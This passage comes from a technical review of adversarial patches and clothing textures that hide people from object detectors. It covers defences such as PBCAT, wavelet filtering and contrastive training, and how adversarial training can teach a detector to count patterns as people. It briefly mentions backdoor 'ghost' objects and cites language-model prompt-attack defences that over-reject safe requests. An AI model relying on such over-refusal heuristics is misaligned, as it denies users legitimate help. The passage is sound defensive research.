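| FCOS | AdvOD | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| DN-DETR | AdvOD | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

PBCAT did better than AdvOD in every case, but on FCOS it improved on ordinary training by only 4 points against AdvPatch. AdvOD made FCOS much more vulnerable to AdvPatch and gave DN-DETR no protection against clothing. With PBCAT, FCOS did well against AdvTexture and poorly against AdvCaT, while DN-DETR did the reverse. A detector's score against one texture is therefore a poor predictor of its score against another.

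Adversarial training can also make a detector worse on ordinary images. The loss was small for Faster R-CNN, which scored 95.4% on unaltered Inria photographs after PBCAT training and 96.2% after ordinary training. But the loss can be much larger with other detectors and training methods. When the spectral researchers applied AdvOD's method to YOLOv8, they replaced YOLOv8's usual backbone because it lost too much accuracy. Even with the new backbone, AP50 on unaltered Inria photographs was only 66.25%.

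In *KDAT* (2025), Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues also found a large drop in accuracy on unaltered images when they fine-tuned Faster R-CNN on patches with plain adversarial training. In one test on COCO, mean average precision rose from 22.9% to 28.5% on images with patches but fell from 48.3% to 35.1% on unaltered images. DETR lost only 1 point on unaltered images in the same test.

KDAT reduces this loss by using two copies of the detector. The teacher copy keeps its original weights and processes unaltered images. The student copy processes the same images with patches and learns to match the teacher's features and scores as well as the correct boxes. In the test above, the student improved on both measures, scoring 34.4% with patches and 50.6% without them. However, an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, needed only 8% to 10% more optimisation steps to fool it.

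### Adding a wavelet filter

The spectral study, from April 2026, puts a filter called Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD) in front of AdvOD's detector. The filter looks for unusually strong contrast at several scales, using a wavelet transform. It converts the image to grey and divides it into blocks of four pixels, with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below them. For each block it calculates three differences:

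(*b* + *d* − *a* − *c*)/2, (*c* + *d* − *a* − *b*)/2 and (*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*)/2.

These three values measure the contrast between left and right, between top and bottom, and along the diagonals. On a plain wall, all three are 0. On a black-and-white stripe (*a* = *c* = 0 and *b* = *d* = 1), the left-right contrast is 1. The filter combines the three values, averages them over neighbouring blocks, and marks a region if the result exceeds 0.17. It then repeats the process on a coarser version of the image to find larger shapes, and blurs every region it has marked.

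A distant person may appear so small that the coarse scales mark their whole body. ASD therefore runs the detector on four versions of the image, one unfiltered and three with increasingly coarse filtering, and combines the boxes.

An attacker can evade ASD with a low-contrast pattern, but l∞ training should make the detector resistant to those. The table shows how well ASD and l∞ training work together for Faster R-CNN. PBCAT's scores come from its own paper because the spectral study doesn't test it.

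| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.99% | 8.93% | 0.21% | 0.32% |
| ASD | 58.78% | 60.16% | 15.86% | 4.71% |
| l∞ training (AdvOD) | 55.46% | 9.59% | 29.08% | 39.59% |
| ASD and l∞ training | 88.00% | 62.04% | 70.08% | 54.64% |
| PBCAT | 77.6% | Not tested | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Against AdvPatch and AdvTexture, the combination gained more than the two separate improvements added together, and it scored about 10 points higher than PBCAT on both. PBCAT did slightly better against AdvCaT. This comparison is reasonably fair because the two papers' scores for AdvOD differ by less than 2 points on each attack they share. ASD needs no retraining, so it could also run in front of a PBCAT detector.

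The researchers tried three adaptive attacks on ASD. One optimised the pattern through the filter and the detector together, one added a penalty for contrast that the filter would detect, and one limited the pattern's brightness range. The attack with the contrast penalty was the most effective against the combination and produced the 88.00% in the table.

Their theoretical argument is weaker than these results. They prove that a small change to the pixels produces small wavelet differences, then wrongly infer that a pattern the filter can't detect must be a small change. A shirt in a single colour has wavelet differences of 0, however much it differs from the wearer's usual clothes. An attacker could also combine colours that look the same in greyscale. AdvCaT's broad areas of a few colours may exploit part of this weakness, which would help explain why the filter helps least against AdvCaT.

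ASD increases the processing time on a desktop graphics card from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image. At that speed, the card processes about 18 images a second, slightly too slow for a camera that takes 20. A version that runs the detector only once takes 23.3 milliseconds and scores 78.91% against AdvPatch.

### Random patches for small datasets

PBCAT trains on 118,287 images, far more than a company may have for a particular camera. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses only 780 images to train a detector for a traffic camera above a side street. The detector detects cars, and the attacker hides a car by putting a patch on its roof.

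ARMOR puts a patch of random pixels in the middle of each car instead of optimising patches during training. It also paints everything outside the labelled boxes black, which focuses training on the cars. Training starts with ordinary images, continues with black backgrounds, and ends with a mixture of both.

Wang and colleagues measure the detector's average confidence for each car, where 0.50 is the usual detection threshold. In the table, the transferred patch was made for the undefended detector, and the adapted patch was made for the detector under test.

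| Training | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, transferred patch | Confidence, adapted patch | Average precision, adapted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| With random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| With random patches and black backgrounds | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Full ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

ARMOR keeps the average confidence above the threshold, but its average precision is hardly better than that of ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned detector still gave the cars higher confidence than nearly everything else in these images, so a much lower threshold would have recovered most of them. Lowering the threshold might not work at a busier site, where more objects could be mistaken for cars.

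The best of the stronger adaptive attacks that Wang and colleagues tried reduced ARMOR's confidence from 0.62 to 0.48, just below the threshold. In a test on a real car with a printed patch made for the undefended detector, the average confidence was 0.75 for ARMOR and 0.38 for ordinary fine-tuning. They found adversarial training with optimised perturbations very unstable and give no scores for it. Their results therefore show that training with random patches can help when there is little data, but not how the method compares with a well-tuned version of PBCAT.

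Average precision dropped to 0.30 because of the black backgrounds in the training images. Everything in those images that wasn't black belonged to a car, so the detector falsely reported many cars in the backgrounds of normal images. Adding the original images back into the training set taught it that a visible background is not evidence of a car, and average precision rose to 0.97.

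## Why training can turn texture into evidence of a person

ARMOR's detector detected cars that weren't there because everything in its training images that wasn't black belonged to a car. A person detector can make the same kind of mistake if engineers put adversarial patterns only on people in its training images. Every object with such a pattern is then a person, so the detector can lower its error by treating the pattern as evidence of one.

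### Shortcuts in the training data

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In the paper's simplest example, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars in the training images were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the shapes' locations instead of their appearance.

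Nothing in those training images favoured shape over position, so the network couldn't have learned from them which rule the researchers wanted. Testing on new images of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem either, since both rules give the right answer on them. Ordinary overfitting, by contrast, causes errors even on such images. Testing a person detector on new photographs in which only people wear the pattern would likewise fail to reveal a shortcut.

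Networks also learn shortcuts from large collections of real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach because most cows in their training images stood on grass. They also mention a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep, an error much like reporting a pedestrian where there is only cloth. More data doesn't necessarily help, because a larger collection usually contains the same associations.

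The simplified sum used earlier to explain hiding attacks shows why training favours the shortcut. The head and limbs contributed +2 each and the adversarial torso −5, for a total of −1 and a confidence of 0.27. Training could correct this by making the detector ignore the pattern, so that the torso contributes 0, the total is 4 and the confidence is 0.98. It could also make the pattern contribute +3, for a total of 7 and a confidence of 0.999. A common training loss for a region that shows a person is −ln(confidence), which is 0.018 when the pattern contributes 0 and 0.0009 when it contributes +3. As long as the pattern never appears without a person, the higher contribution lowers the loss without causing errors elsewhere.

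Suppose someone hangs the shirt on a fence, and the fence contributes −2. The detector that ignores the pattern has a confidence of 0.12. The one that counts it as +3 has a confidence of 0.73 and reports a person.

### How often the pattern has to appear elsewhere

Suppose the training images contain 1,000 candidate regions, of which 100 show people and 900 show background. A region chosen at random shows a person with probability 0.1. If half of the people wear the pattern, how useful it is as a cue for a person depends on how many background regions also show it.

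| Background regions with the pattern | Probability that a patterned region shows a person | How many times more common the pattern is on people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/50 = 1 | No limit |
| 50 | 50/100 = 0.5 | 9 |
| 450 | 50/500 = 0.1 | 1 |

If no background regions have the pattern, every region that has it is a person. Increasing the pattern's contribution then keeps lowering the loss, so the contribution grows until training ends or a penalty on large weights stops it. With 50 patterned background regions, half of the people and 5.6% of the background have the pattern, so it is nine times more common on people. If the pattern were independent of all other evidence, its ideal contribution to the sum would be ln 9, or about +2.2. With 450, half of the background has the pattern too, so it provides no evidence of a person and its ideal contribution is ln 1, or 0.

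Removing the cue therefore requires the pattern to appear in the same proportion of people as of backgrounds, not just in the same number of each.

The count leaves out several things that affect real training, including the weight the loss gives each region. If every person counted nine times as much as a background region, a patterned region in the middle row would have a weighted probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5. But the starting probability would also rise, from 0.1 to 0.5. The pattern would still be nine times more common on people, so it would take the same number of patterned backgrounds to make the cue useless.

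Giving extra weight to hard examples does change the probability. Many training methods concentrate on regions the detector gets wrong, such as a patterned background it mistakes for a person. If each of the 50 patterned backgrounds counted nine times, they would lower the probability to 0.1, just as 450 with normal weight would. This effect is limited because the extra weight disappears once the detector stops making the mistake.

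The count also leaves out all evidence except the pattern. If the detector already recognises a body with high confidence, another cue can barely reduce the loss. But adversarial patterns are designed to cancel the evidence from the body, so a large error remains, which the detector can remove by learning the pattern as evidence of a person.

Finally, a candidate box that covers part of a person can still count as background. Faster R-CNN labels a box as background if it overlaps every annotated object by less than 0.3. The 30-pixel PBCAT patch in the earlier example covers 23% of the person's box, so a candidate drawn tightly around it is a background example filled with adversarial pattern. A box around a patterned outfit that covers 85% of the wearer's box counts as a person. A chest patch may therefore supply a few counterexamples to the shortcut by itself, while a full outfit supplies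 hardly any. This is deduced from the labelling rule, not measured, but it suggests that training on whole garments carries a greater risk of the shortcut.

### Evidence from detectors

The most direct evidence comes from a test by Huang and colleagues, in which a detector trained with AT-Mix reported people in 46.9% of texture-only inputs. The rate was 7.3% with their own method, which trains the detector to distinguish people from such inputs. This difference shows that the fault depends heavily on the training method.

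The 46.9% figure doesn't show how much adversarial training contributed. Some patterns cause false person boxes even on undefended detectors, as the tiled *AdvReal* pattern did on YOLOv5. The right comparison is with a detector never trained on adversarial patterns. If that detector reported people on 2% of the same inputs, adversarial training would account for nearly the whole problem, but if it reported them on 30%, training would only have made an existing weakness worse. The figures also come from a preprint that compares its own method with a baseline, so an independent replication would be valuable.

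*PBCAT* places its patches at random to try to prevent a related fault, in which the patch reveals the bounding box. If a patch were always in the middle of the box, its position would give the box's centre. Since PBCAT scales its patches to the box, a patch width of 30 pixels would also imply a box diagonal of about 108 pixels. For a standing person of typical proportions, the centre and diagonal are enough to draw the whole box without using any evidence from the body.

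The random patch positions follow a bell curve centred on the middle of the box. A patch's position is therefore a less exact guide to the box's centre, but its size still indicates the box's size, and its presence still indicates an object. Putting patches on every kind of object, and on only half of the objects, probably makes the patches weaker evidence of a person in particular. *PBCAT* presents the leak as a possibility and doesn't measure it.

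A detector can use a shortcut only if it can recognise the cue, and adversarial patches are easy to recognise. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) collected 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in public places, with the patch usually filling about 2% of the picture. They then trained a Faster R-CNN to find patches as well as ordinary objects, using images with other patches digitally pasted in. Its AP50 for patches in the real photographs was 94.3%. A version trained on patches of random noise instead of adversarial ones scored 93.6%.

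The high score of the noise-trained version suggests that colour, shape and strong texture are enough to identify a patch. A person detector that learns this shortcut from its training patterns could therefore apply it to quite different ones, and perhaps to harmless objects. The most confident false alarms in Braunegg and colleagues' tests were mostly on colourful, highly textured objects. When the researchers trained the network to find only patches, it scored 73.9% when trained on adversarial patches and 47.8% when trained on noise, so adversarial patterns also have features of their own. All these experiments labelled the patches "patch" rather than "person", so they show that the cue is available but not that a person detector will use it.

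Training on a fixed set of stored patterns provides further indirect evidence. In *DOEPatch*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) pasted stored patches onto people in 120 photographs and added the photographs to the training data of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. One retrained YOLOv3 improved by 64.67 points of average precision against the patch it had trained on. But all the retrained YOLOv3 detectors did worse than the original against UpcPatch, an older patch that looks very different. UpcPatch had reduced the original's score only from 87.00% to 84.06%, so there was little to gain, but this doesn't explain why the scores fell. Tan and colleagues suggest that the retrained detectors had come to favour the features of their training patches.

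Another of their results looks more like a shortcut. After retraining, one version of YOLOv3 improved by 48.01 points on people with its training patch and by 3.93 points on unaltered photographs. Adding these gains to the original detector's scores in the paper's main comparison gives 93.1% with the patch and 90.9% without it, so the patch would have made people slightly easier to detect. The gap is small, though, and the main comparison may have used different test images. The retrained Faster R-CNN shows no sign of this effect, since the same calculation gives it about 81% with its training patch, well below the original Faster R-CNN's 91% on unaltered photographs.

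*TRACE*, a method for fine-tuning YOLO detectors, addresses the same problem. According to the paper, conventional adversarial training often overfits to specific patches, and a patch's location, rotation and brightness are sources of misleading correlations.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates such a correlation deliberately by planting a chosen pattern in a small part of a detector's training data, so that the pattern later controls the detector's output. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* lists "ghost" objects among the possible effects, so detectors can learn to report an object because of a pattern. In adversarial training, nobody intends the detector to learn this, and the labels are correct.

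Defences for language models can develop a comparable fault. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues studied models trained to reject malicious instructions hidden in text. The models rejected most attacks, but they relied on narrow correlations in the training examples and also systematically rejected safe requests.

### Whether a stronger training attack prevents the shortcut

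The co-occurrence argument assumes that the same kind of pattern keeps appearing on people. In min-max training it shouldn't, because the attack searches for the pattern that most increases the detector's error. Suppose the detector has started to treat bright zigzags as evidence of a person. Zigzags now make a person easier to detect, so a strong attack produces a different pattern. Zigzags then disappear from the training images, and the loss no longer rewards the shortcut.

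If this is right, the main causes should be stored patterns, which never change, and weak attacks, whose patterns vary too little. A weak attack might take only a few steps from the same starting point each time, so its patterns could share a recognisable grain even though their details differ.

Research on image classifiers found a similar effect in one-step adversarial training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image *x* with the correct label *y* in a single step:

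*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*J*(θ, *x*, *y*)).

Here *J* is the training loss, and ∇*J* is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack is PGD with a single step of size ε. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on images altered this way. The network then classified FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones, even though FGSM is designed to cause errors. Its five best guesses included the correct class for 95.9% to 96.9% of FGSM images, depending on ε, and for 93.2% of unaltered images.

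Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. The calculation uses the correct label, so the change to the pixels can carry information about it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning* (2019) says the most likely reason is that the change is predictable and the network can identify it. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) offers a geometric explanation. After one-step training, the gradient at the altered image can point slightly against the gradient at the original, so a step that should raise the loss may lower it. Both explanations depend on an attack that is too simple to respond to what the network has learned.

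To avoid label leaking, Kurakin and colleagues recommend one-step methods that don't use the correct label directly. For a person detector, however, both the pattern's pixels and its position can leak the label. Training software uses the annotated boxes to place the patterns, so a pattern calculated without labels would still mark a person if it appeared only inside person boxes.

A stronger attack can't fully prevent a detector from learning to treat a pasted square as evidence of a person. Whatever colours the attack chooses, the square usually has a sharp border and hides part of the body, and the detector can learn to recognise those features. PBCAT instead adds a change to the existing pixels, so its attack could in principle leave a person almost unaltered if every visible change helped the detector.

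A stronger attack also doesn't remove a shortcut that has already formed. Once zigzags are absent from the training images, the loss no longer pushes the detector to rely on them more or less. Only images that show zigzags without a person raise the loss for treating zigzags as evidence of a person. PBCAT spreads faint changes over the whole image, including the background, but at 4/255 they look nothing like a printed shirt.

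*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies artificial data with two features. The core feature always matches the correct label, while the spurious feature usually matches it, for example in 95% of cases. The paper compares two procedures. One calculates the adversarial changes once, using a classifier trained on clean data, and the other recalculates them at every step. Both had similar effects on the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature, a theoretical result that seems at first to contradict the idea that recalculating the attack matters.

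That spurious feature was part of the data before any attack, like the grass behind a cow. The texture shortcut uses a feature that the attack creates, so changing the attack also changes the feature. The result therefore doesn't contradict the argument about stronger attacks, but it does show that how hard each feature is to learn matters. On strongly skewed data, the adversarial changes increased reliance on the spurious feature when it was easier to learn than the core feature, and reduced it when the core feature was much easier. A distant pedestrian in a bright patterned coat probably resembles the first case, because the coat is easier to recognise than the faint outline of the body. This is only an analogy, since Wang and colleagues' theory covers linear classifiers, not detectors.

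A direct test would be to train the same detector three times, once each with stored patterns, one-step patterns and many-step patterns, and measure the texture false positive rate of each version. If the argument is right, the version trained with many-step patterns should have by far the lowest rate.

### Why general texture bias is a different question

The texture shortcut is easy to confuse with texture bias, the broader claim that neural networks tend to recognise objects by their surface rather than their shape. Geirhos and others tested this with images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually named the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to name the surface.

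Adversarial training seems to have the opposite effect on classifiers. Zhang and Zhu reported in 2019 that l∞ training makes them rely more on shape. Their result doesn't show that adversarial training protects a detector against the texture shortcut, because l∞ training spreads faint changes over the whole image, while patch training can put a strong pattern on every person and on nothing else. A detector could become less sensitive to fur or brickwork and still learn that one kind of printed pattern means "person".

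*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original claim. It points out that the combined images often kept some of the second object's outline and colour along with its texture. The texture also filled the background, which gave it more weight than the shape. The people in the experiment clicked on silhouettes to answer, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape.

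Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or cut the image into squares and shuffled them. A 3-by-3 grid mainly destroys the overall outline, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals, for 20 people and two versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

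| Information removed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% |

The network with basic training depended far more on local shape than on texture, and modern training reduced that dependence. But the alterations weren't equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling on the finer grid left less than a fifth of the shape information. The large drop for local shape may therefore be partly due to the stronger alteration. They acknowledge that no filter can completely isolate one kind of information.

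Their comparison of image types is more relevant to person detectors. Using the same architecture and similar training, they found that networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images more on texture. The networks learned to use whatever separated the classes in their own data. An adversarially trained person detector can do the same, so it can learn the texture shortcut without having a general preference for texture.

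"Texture" also means different things in the two debates. Burgert and colleagues define it by repetition and fine surface detail, so the outlines of AdvCaT's large polygons would be closer to local shape under their definitions.

### Phantom pedestrians and unfamiliar patterns

A detector with a texture shortcut may report a person when a patterned shirt hangs on a washing line or lies folded on a car seat, or when the pattern appears on a poster. The false alarms reported by Braunegg and colleagues suggest that other busy patterns could have the same effect, so people uninvolved in an attack might also cause false detections with a colourful rug or banner.

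The 46.9% rate is a share of test inputs, so it doesn't measure how often a car would meet such an object. It does suggest that a tracker would offer little protection. If the detector responds to a given garment the same way in every frame, the phantom pedestrian is detected as steadily as a real one. If each frame instead has an independent 46.9% chance of a false detection, the probability of three detections in a row within 28 frames is about 84%.

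An attacker could exploit the texture shortcut. Making a detector report a particular object that isn't there normally takes some effort. Braunegg and colleagues designed patches to do this, including some that imitate a person. Their patches for Faster R-CNN made it report the intended object in 50% of digital tests but in only 17% of photographs of the printed patches. If a detector has learned the texture shortcut, the attacker might need only a pattern like those used in training. Hanging it beside a road could make cars brake, so a defence against attacks that hide people would have made it easier to fake them.

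Second, the shortcut gives weak protection against patterns that the detector hasn't been trained on. In the simplified sum, the detector with the shortcut gave familiar patterns a contribution of +3, but an unfamiliar pattern can still contribute −5. The total is then −1 and the confidence is 0.27, the same as with no defence.

The shortcut also weakens the training signal that could strengthen the evidence from the head and limbs. With the usual loss, the signal to raise a person's score is proportional to 1 − confidence. It is 0.018 if the detector ignores the pattern and 0.0009, about 20 times weaker, if the detector adds 3 to the score for the pattern.

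Huang and colleagues also link the shortcut to weak protection against other attacks, but poor results on new patterns don't prove that a detector has learned the shortcut. A detector might learn to ignore its training patterns, rather than treat them as evidence of a person, and still fail against a new pattern. This could also explain why Gittings and colleagues' detector resisted familiar patches but failed against new ones. Only tests on inputs that contain only texture can distinguish the two cases.

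A detector can do well on new patterns and still rely on a shortcut. A shortcut tied to a few training patterns gives little protection against new ones, but a detector that counts almost any bright printed pattern as a person could detect people wearing many new patterns. It would also produce far more phantoms than a detector with the narrower shortcut, which produces them only where those few training patterns appear. PBCAT's gains against AdvTexture and AdvCaT may well reflect better recognition of the body, but every garment in those tests had a person inside it, so a broad shortcut could also have raised the scores.

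## Training methods that stop texture counting as evidence

A detector can learn the texture shortcut when nothing in its training penalises it for doing so. Engineers can add that penalty through the training images, the labels or the network's internal features. Another approach uses a statistical method to separate the effect of a patch from misleading correlations. All of these methods risk making the pattern count as evidence against a person, which would cause the detector to miss the wearer again.

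### Showing the pattern without a person

The most direct remedy is to add examples of texture without a person to the training images, such as an empty shirt on a hanger or a printed panel on a wall. These examples have no labeled person, so every candidate box on them counts as background, and the loss rises whenever the detector reports a person there.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, tested this idea by planting a cue in an image classifier's training data. They trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. After 30 normal passes through the data, they added a faint square, 4 pixels wide, to the lower-right corner of every automobile image, kept the labels correct, and continued training.

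Shortcut sensitivity is the share of 9,000 test images of things other than automobiles for which the network's answer changed when the square was added. It was 0.012 before the square appeared in training and 0.335 afterwards. The network also recognised only 48.3% of automobiles without the square, probably because every automobile in the second phase had one, so its absence had become evidence against an automobile. A person detector with the equivalent fault would miss people in ordinary clothes. PBCAT reduces this risk by leaving about half of the objects without a patch.

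Zhang and colleagues then trained the network a little further with 10, 50 or 200 added images. In the main condition, about half of these were counterexamples, which showed other things with the square and were correctly labeled. The rest showed automobiles without the square. One control used the same images with the square left out, and another used random images. In every condition, each training pass also included 5,000 images from the original training set. The table shows how far the sensitivity fell from 0.335.

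| Images added | With counterexamples | Same images, no square | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

In both controls, the sensitivity fell by 0.08 to 0.09 regardless of how many images the researchers added, so that much of the improvement probably came from the extra training on the original images. The rest depended on showing the square on the wrong kind of object. With 50 added images, only about 25 of which had the square, the sensitivity fell to about 0.101. With 200 added images, it fell to about 0.058, still well above the original 0.012.

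The counterexamples beat the matched control in all five independently trained networks. The p-value was 0.031, the lowest possible for this test with five pairs. The average advantage with 50 images was 0.146 (95% confidence interval 0.120 to 0.177).

Targeted evidence also worked better than more data in a second experiment, a simulated search for the best material in which a model had converged on the wrong region. Five observations from the neglected region corrected the model in all 19 runs, while ten random observations corrected it in none.

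Automobile recognition recovered from 48.3% to 80.5% after the update with 50 images. It's unclear how much of the recovery came from breaking the shortcut, because the added images included automobiles without the square and Zhang and colleagues don't give the corresponding figure for the controls.

Their experiment was also easier than the problem in a person detector. The square was identical every time, and they chose its strength partly to ensure that a clear shortcut formed. Adversarial patterns vary, and they also weaken the evidence from the body. However, the experiment required knowing the misleading cue in advance, which is a serious limitation in most applications but not here, because engineers who train on adversarial patterns made those patterns themselves and can easily put them on a wall.

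### When counterexamples go too far

The images added in the CIFAR-10 experiment showed the square only on things other than automobiles. A network could learn from them that the square is evidence against an automobile. Neither measurement would reveal this, because the sensitivity test used no automobiles and the recognition test used automobiles without the square. In a person detector, the same mistake would let someone wearing the pattern go undetected.

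In the earlier example with 100 people and 900 background regions, suppose the engineers put the pattern on 810 backgrounds but only 5 people. A background region is then 18 times as likely as a person to carry the pattern. The pattern's ideal contribution to the person score is ln(0.05/0.9), or about −2.9, so it counts as evidence against a person.

When a person is fully visible, the head and limbs contribute +2 each. The total is 1.1 and the confidence is 0.75, so the detector still finds the person. If a parked car hides the limbs, their +2 is lost. The total drops to −0.9 and the confidence to 0.29, and the detector misses the person. A test using only fully visible people would not show this fault, so a fair test also needs people wearing the pattern who are partly hidden or far away.

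*The Watermark Shortcut* (Müller and Debus, 2026) describes a close parallel in audio. When synthetic recordings in the training data carry a watermark and human ones don't, detectors of synthetic speech learn to treat the watermark as evidence that speech is fake. An attacker can then remove the watermark to pass off synthetic speech as human, or add one to a real recording to discredit it. Müller and Debus propose retraining with watermarks on both kinds of speech. For a person detector, the equivalent is training on images in which the pattern appears on people and on backgrounds in similar proportions.

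The patterned people and the patterned backgrounds also have to look alike in other ways. If the people wear folded, shaded cloth and the backgrounds show flat squares with sharp edges, the detector can learn that folded patterned cloth means a person, and it would still detect an empty shirt as one. Rendering the same garment with and without a body inside would give much better counterexamples.

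Even good counterexamples directly correct only the patterns they show. A new pattern may look different enough that the detector treats it as evidence of a person, or it may still cancel the evidence from the head and limbs. Including many patterns and ordinary busy fabrics should help with both problems, and would also make a patterned coat in a shop window less likely to cause a false alarm. A poster with a photograph of a person is a different problem, because the detector responds to the pictured body and not to a texture.

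### Giving patches their own label

Labelling an adversarial patch as background is crude, because it puts the patch in the same class as road and sky. In *Adversarial YOLO*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021) add a patch class to YOLOv2. The resulting detector, AD-YOLO, is meant to draw one box around the person and another around the patch. They used an adversarial training process to build a set of patched Inria photographs, then trained the detector on these and on ordinary photographs from Inria and PASCAL VOC.

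*Adversarial YOLO* reports that AD-YOLO had an average precision of 80.31% under white-box patch attacks, compared with 33.93% for the original YOLOv2. On unaltered PASCAL VOC images, mean average precision fell by only 0.70 points. The extra class adds very little computation because the network computes only one more score for each box it already examines.

The separate patch class gives the detector a correct label for a patch with nobody behind it. The detector should label a poster with an adversarial pattern as a patch instead of a person, and driving software could treat that detection as a warning without assuming a pedestrian is there. This only works if the training images also include patches away from people. If every training patch is on a person, the detector can learn to report both classes whenever a patch appears.

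AD-YOLO did much worse in *PBCAT*'s tests. The researchers rebuilt it from its published description, using Faster R-CNN instead of YOLOv2, and adapted the attacks to the rebuilt detector. Against AdvPatch, its AP50 was 39.0%, compared with 37.3% for an undefended detector. On unaltered Inria photographs, the defense lowered AP50 from 96.2% to 90.0%. Against the clothing textures, it scored 0.5% or less. The rebuilt version may be weaker than the original, and the two papers use different detectors, so the drop from 80.31% to 39.0% can't be attributed to the adaptive attack alone.

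Adding a patch class to a detector does not directly restore the evidence of a person that the pattern cancels. An adaptive attacker can add the patch score to the attack objective and search for a pattern that lowers both the patch and person scores, so that the detector reports neither. Adversarial textures also look quite unlike a square patch, so the detector may not recognise them as patches.

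Full outfits cause another difficulty because an outfit that covers 85% of the wearer's box needs almost the same box as the person, whereas a chest patch, which covers perhaps 12%, needs a clearly different one. YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN make their class probabilities add up to 1, so a high patch probability in a shared box forces a low person probability. If the patch class gets 0.7, the person class can get at most 0.3, below the usual threshold of 0.5. A detector could avoid this by giving each class a separate yes-or-no score. This effect probably doesn't explain much of AD-YOLO's failure in *PBCAT*, though, because the undefended detector scored just as badly against the textures.

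Ordinary clothes could cause the same competition between labels. A detector might mistake a vivid patterned coat for a patch, as the detectors in *APRICOT* did with colourful objects, and fail to label the wearer as a person.

### Comparing features instead of labels

Labels specify the correct answer but not the evidence the network should use to reach it. Huang and colleagues' method, InsCAT, also trains the features from which the detector calculates its answer. For each person, a component called SICA makes the features of the person wearing an adversarial pattern more similar to those of a matched example without the pattern, and less similar to those of texture-only examples.

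Losses of this kind are called contrastive. Their usual general form, which may differ from InsCAT's own, is

*L* = −ln [ exp(sim(*a*, *p*)/τ) / ( exp(sim(*a*, *p*)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(*a*, *n*)/τ) ) ].

Here *a* is the list of features for the patterned person, *p* is the list for the same person without the pattern, and *n* is the list for a texture-only example. The sum runs over all the texture-only examples. The function sim measures how similar two lists are, often as the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

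Suppose there is one texture-only example and τ is 0.1. At first the pattern dominates the features, so the patterned person has a similarity of 0.8 to the empty shirt and 0.2 to the same person in plain clothes. The loss is ln(1 + e⁶), or about 6. If training changes these similarities to 0.1 and 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.0003. The network can't reach this lower loss by detecting the pattern alone, because the pattern is the same on the person and on the empty shirt.

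Both comparisons are necessary. With only the pull towards the unpatterned person, the network could turn any adversarial pattern into features typical of a person, and it would then detect a person in an empty shirt. The push away from empty shirts would not by itself determine what the patterned person's features should be, so the network might distinguish the person from the shirt by something irrelevant, such as the wall behind the shirt.

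The pull also protects against overcorrection. In the simplified sum, a person in ordinary clothes has a total of 5, and matching the patterned person to that example pushes their total towards 5. Labelling an empty shirt as background sets no such target. Any negative contribution from the pattern would satisfy that label, including one large enough to make the detector miss a half-visible wearer.

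Huang and colleagues say that InsCAT's two other named components, ROPO and Guard, maintain "online attack pressure" and coordinate the training. In machine learning, "online" usually means running during training instead of using stored results. That meaning would fit the earlier argument that fixed patterns encourage the shortcut.

InsCAT lowered the texture false positive rate to 7.3%, less than a sixth of AT-Mix's. It probably did not do this by reporting fewer people everywhere, because its F1 score in trials with printed clothes was high.

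If false detections were independent from frame to frame, a tracker that required detections in three consecutive frames would register a phantom in about 1% of 28-frame approaches, compared with about 84% at AT-Mix's false-detection rate. The tracker would not protect against a garment that fooled the detector in every frame.

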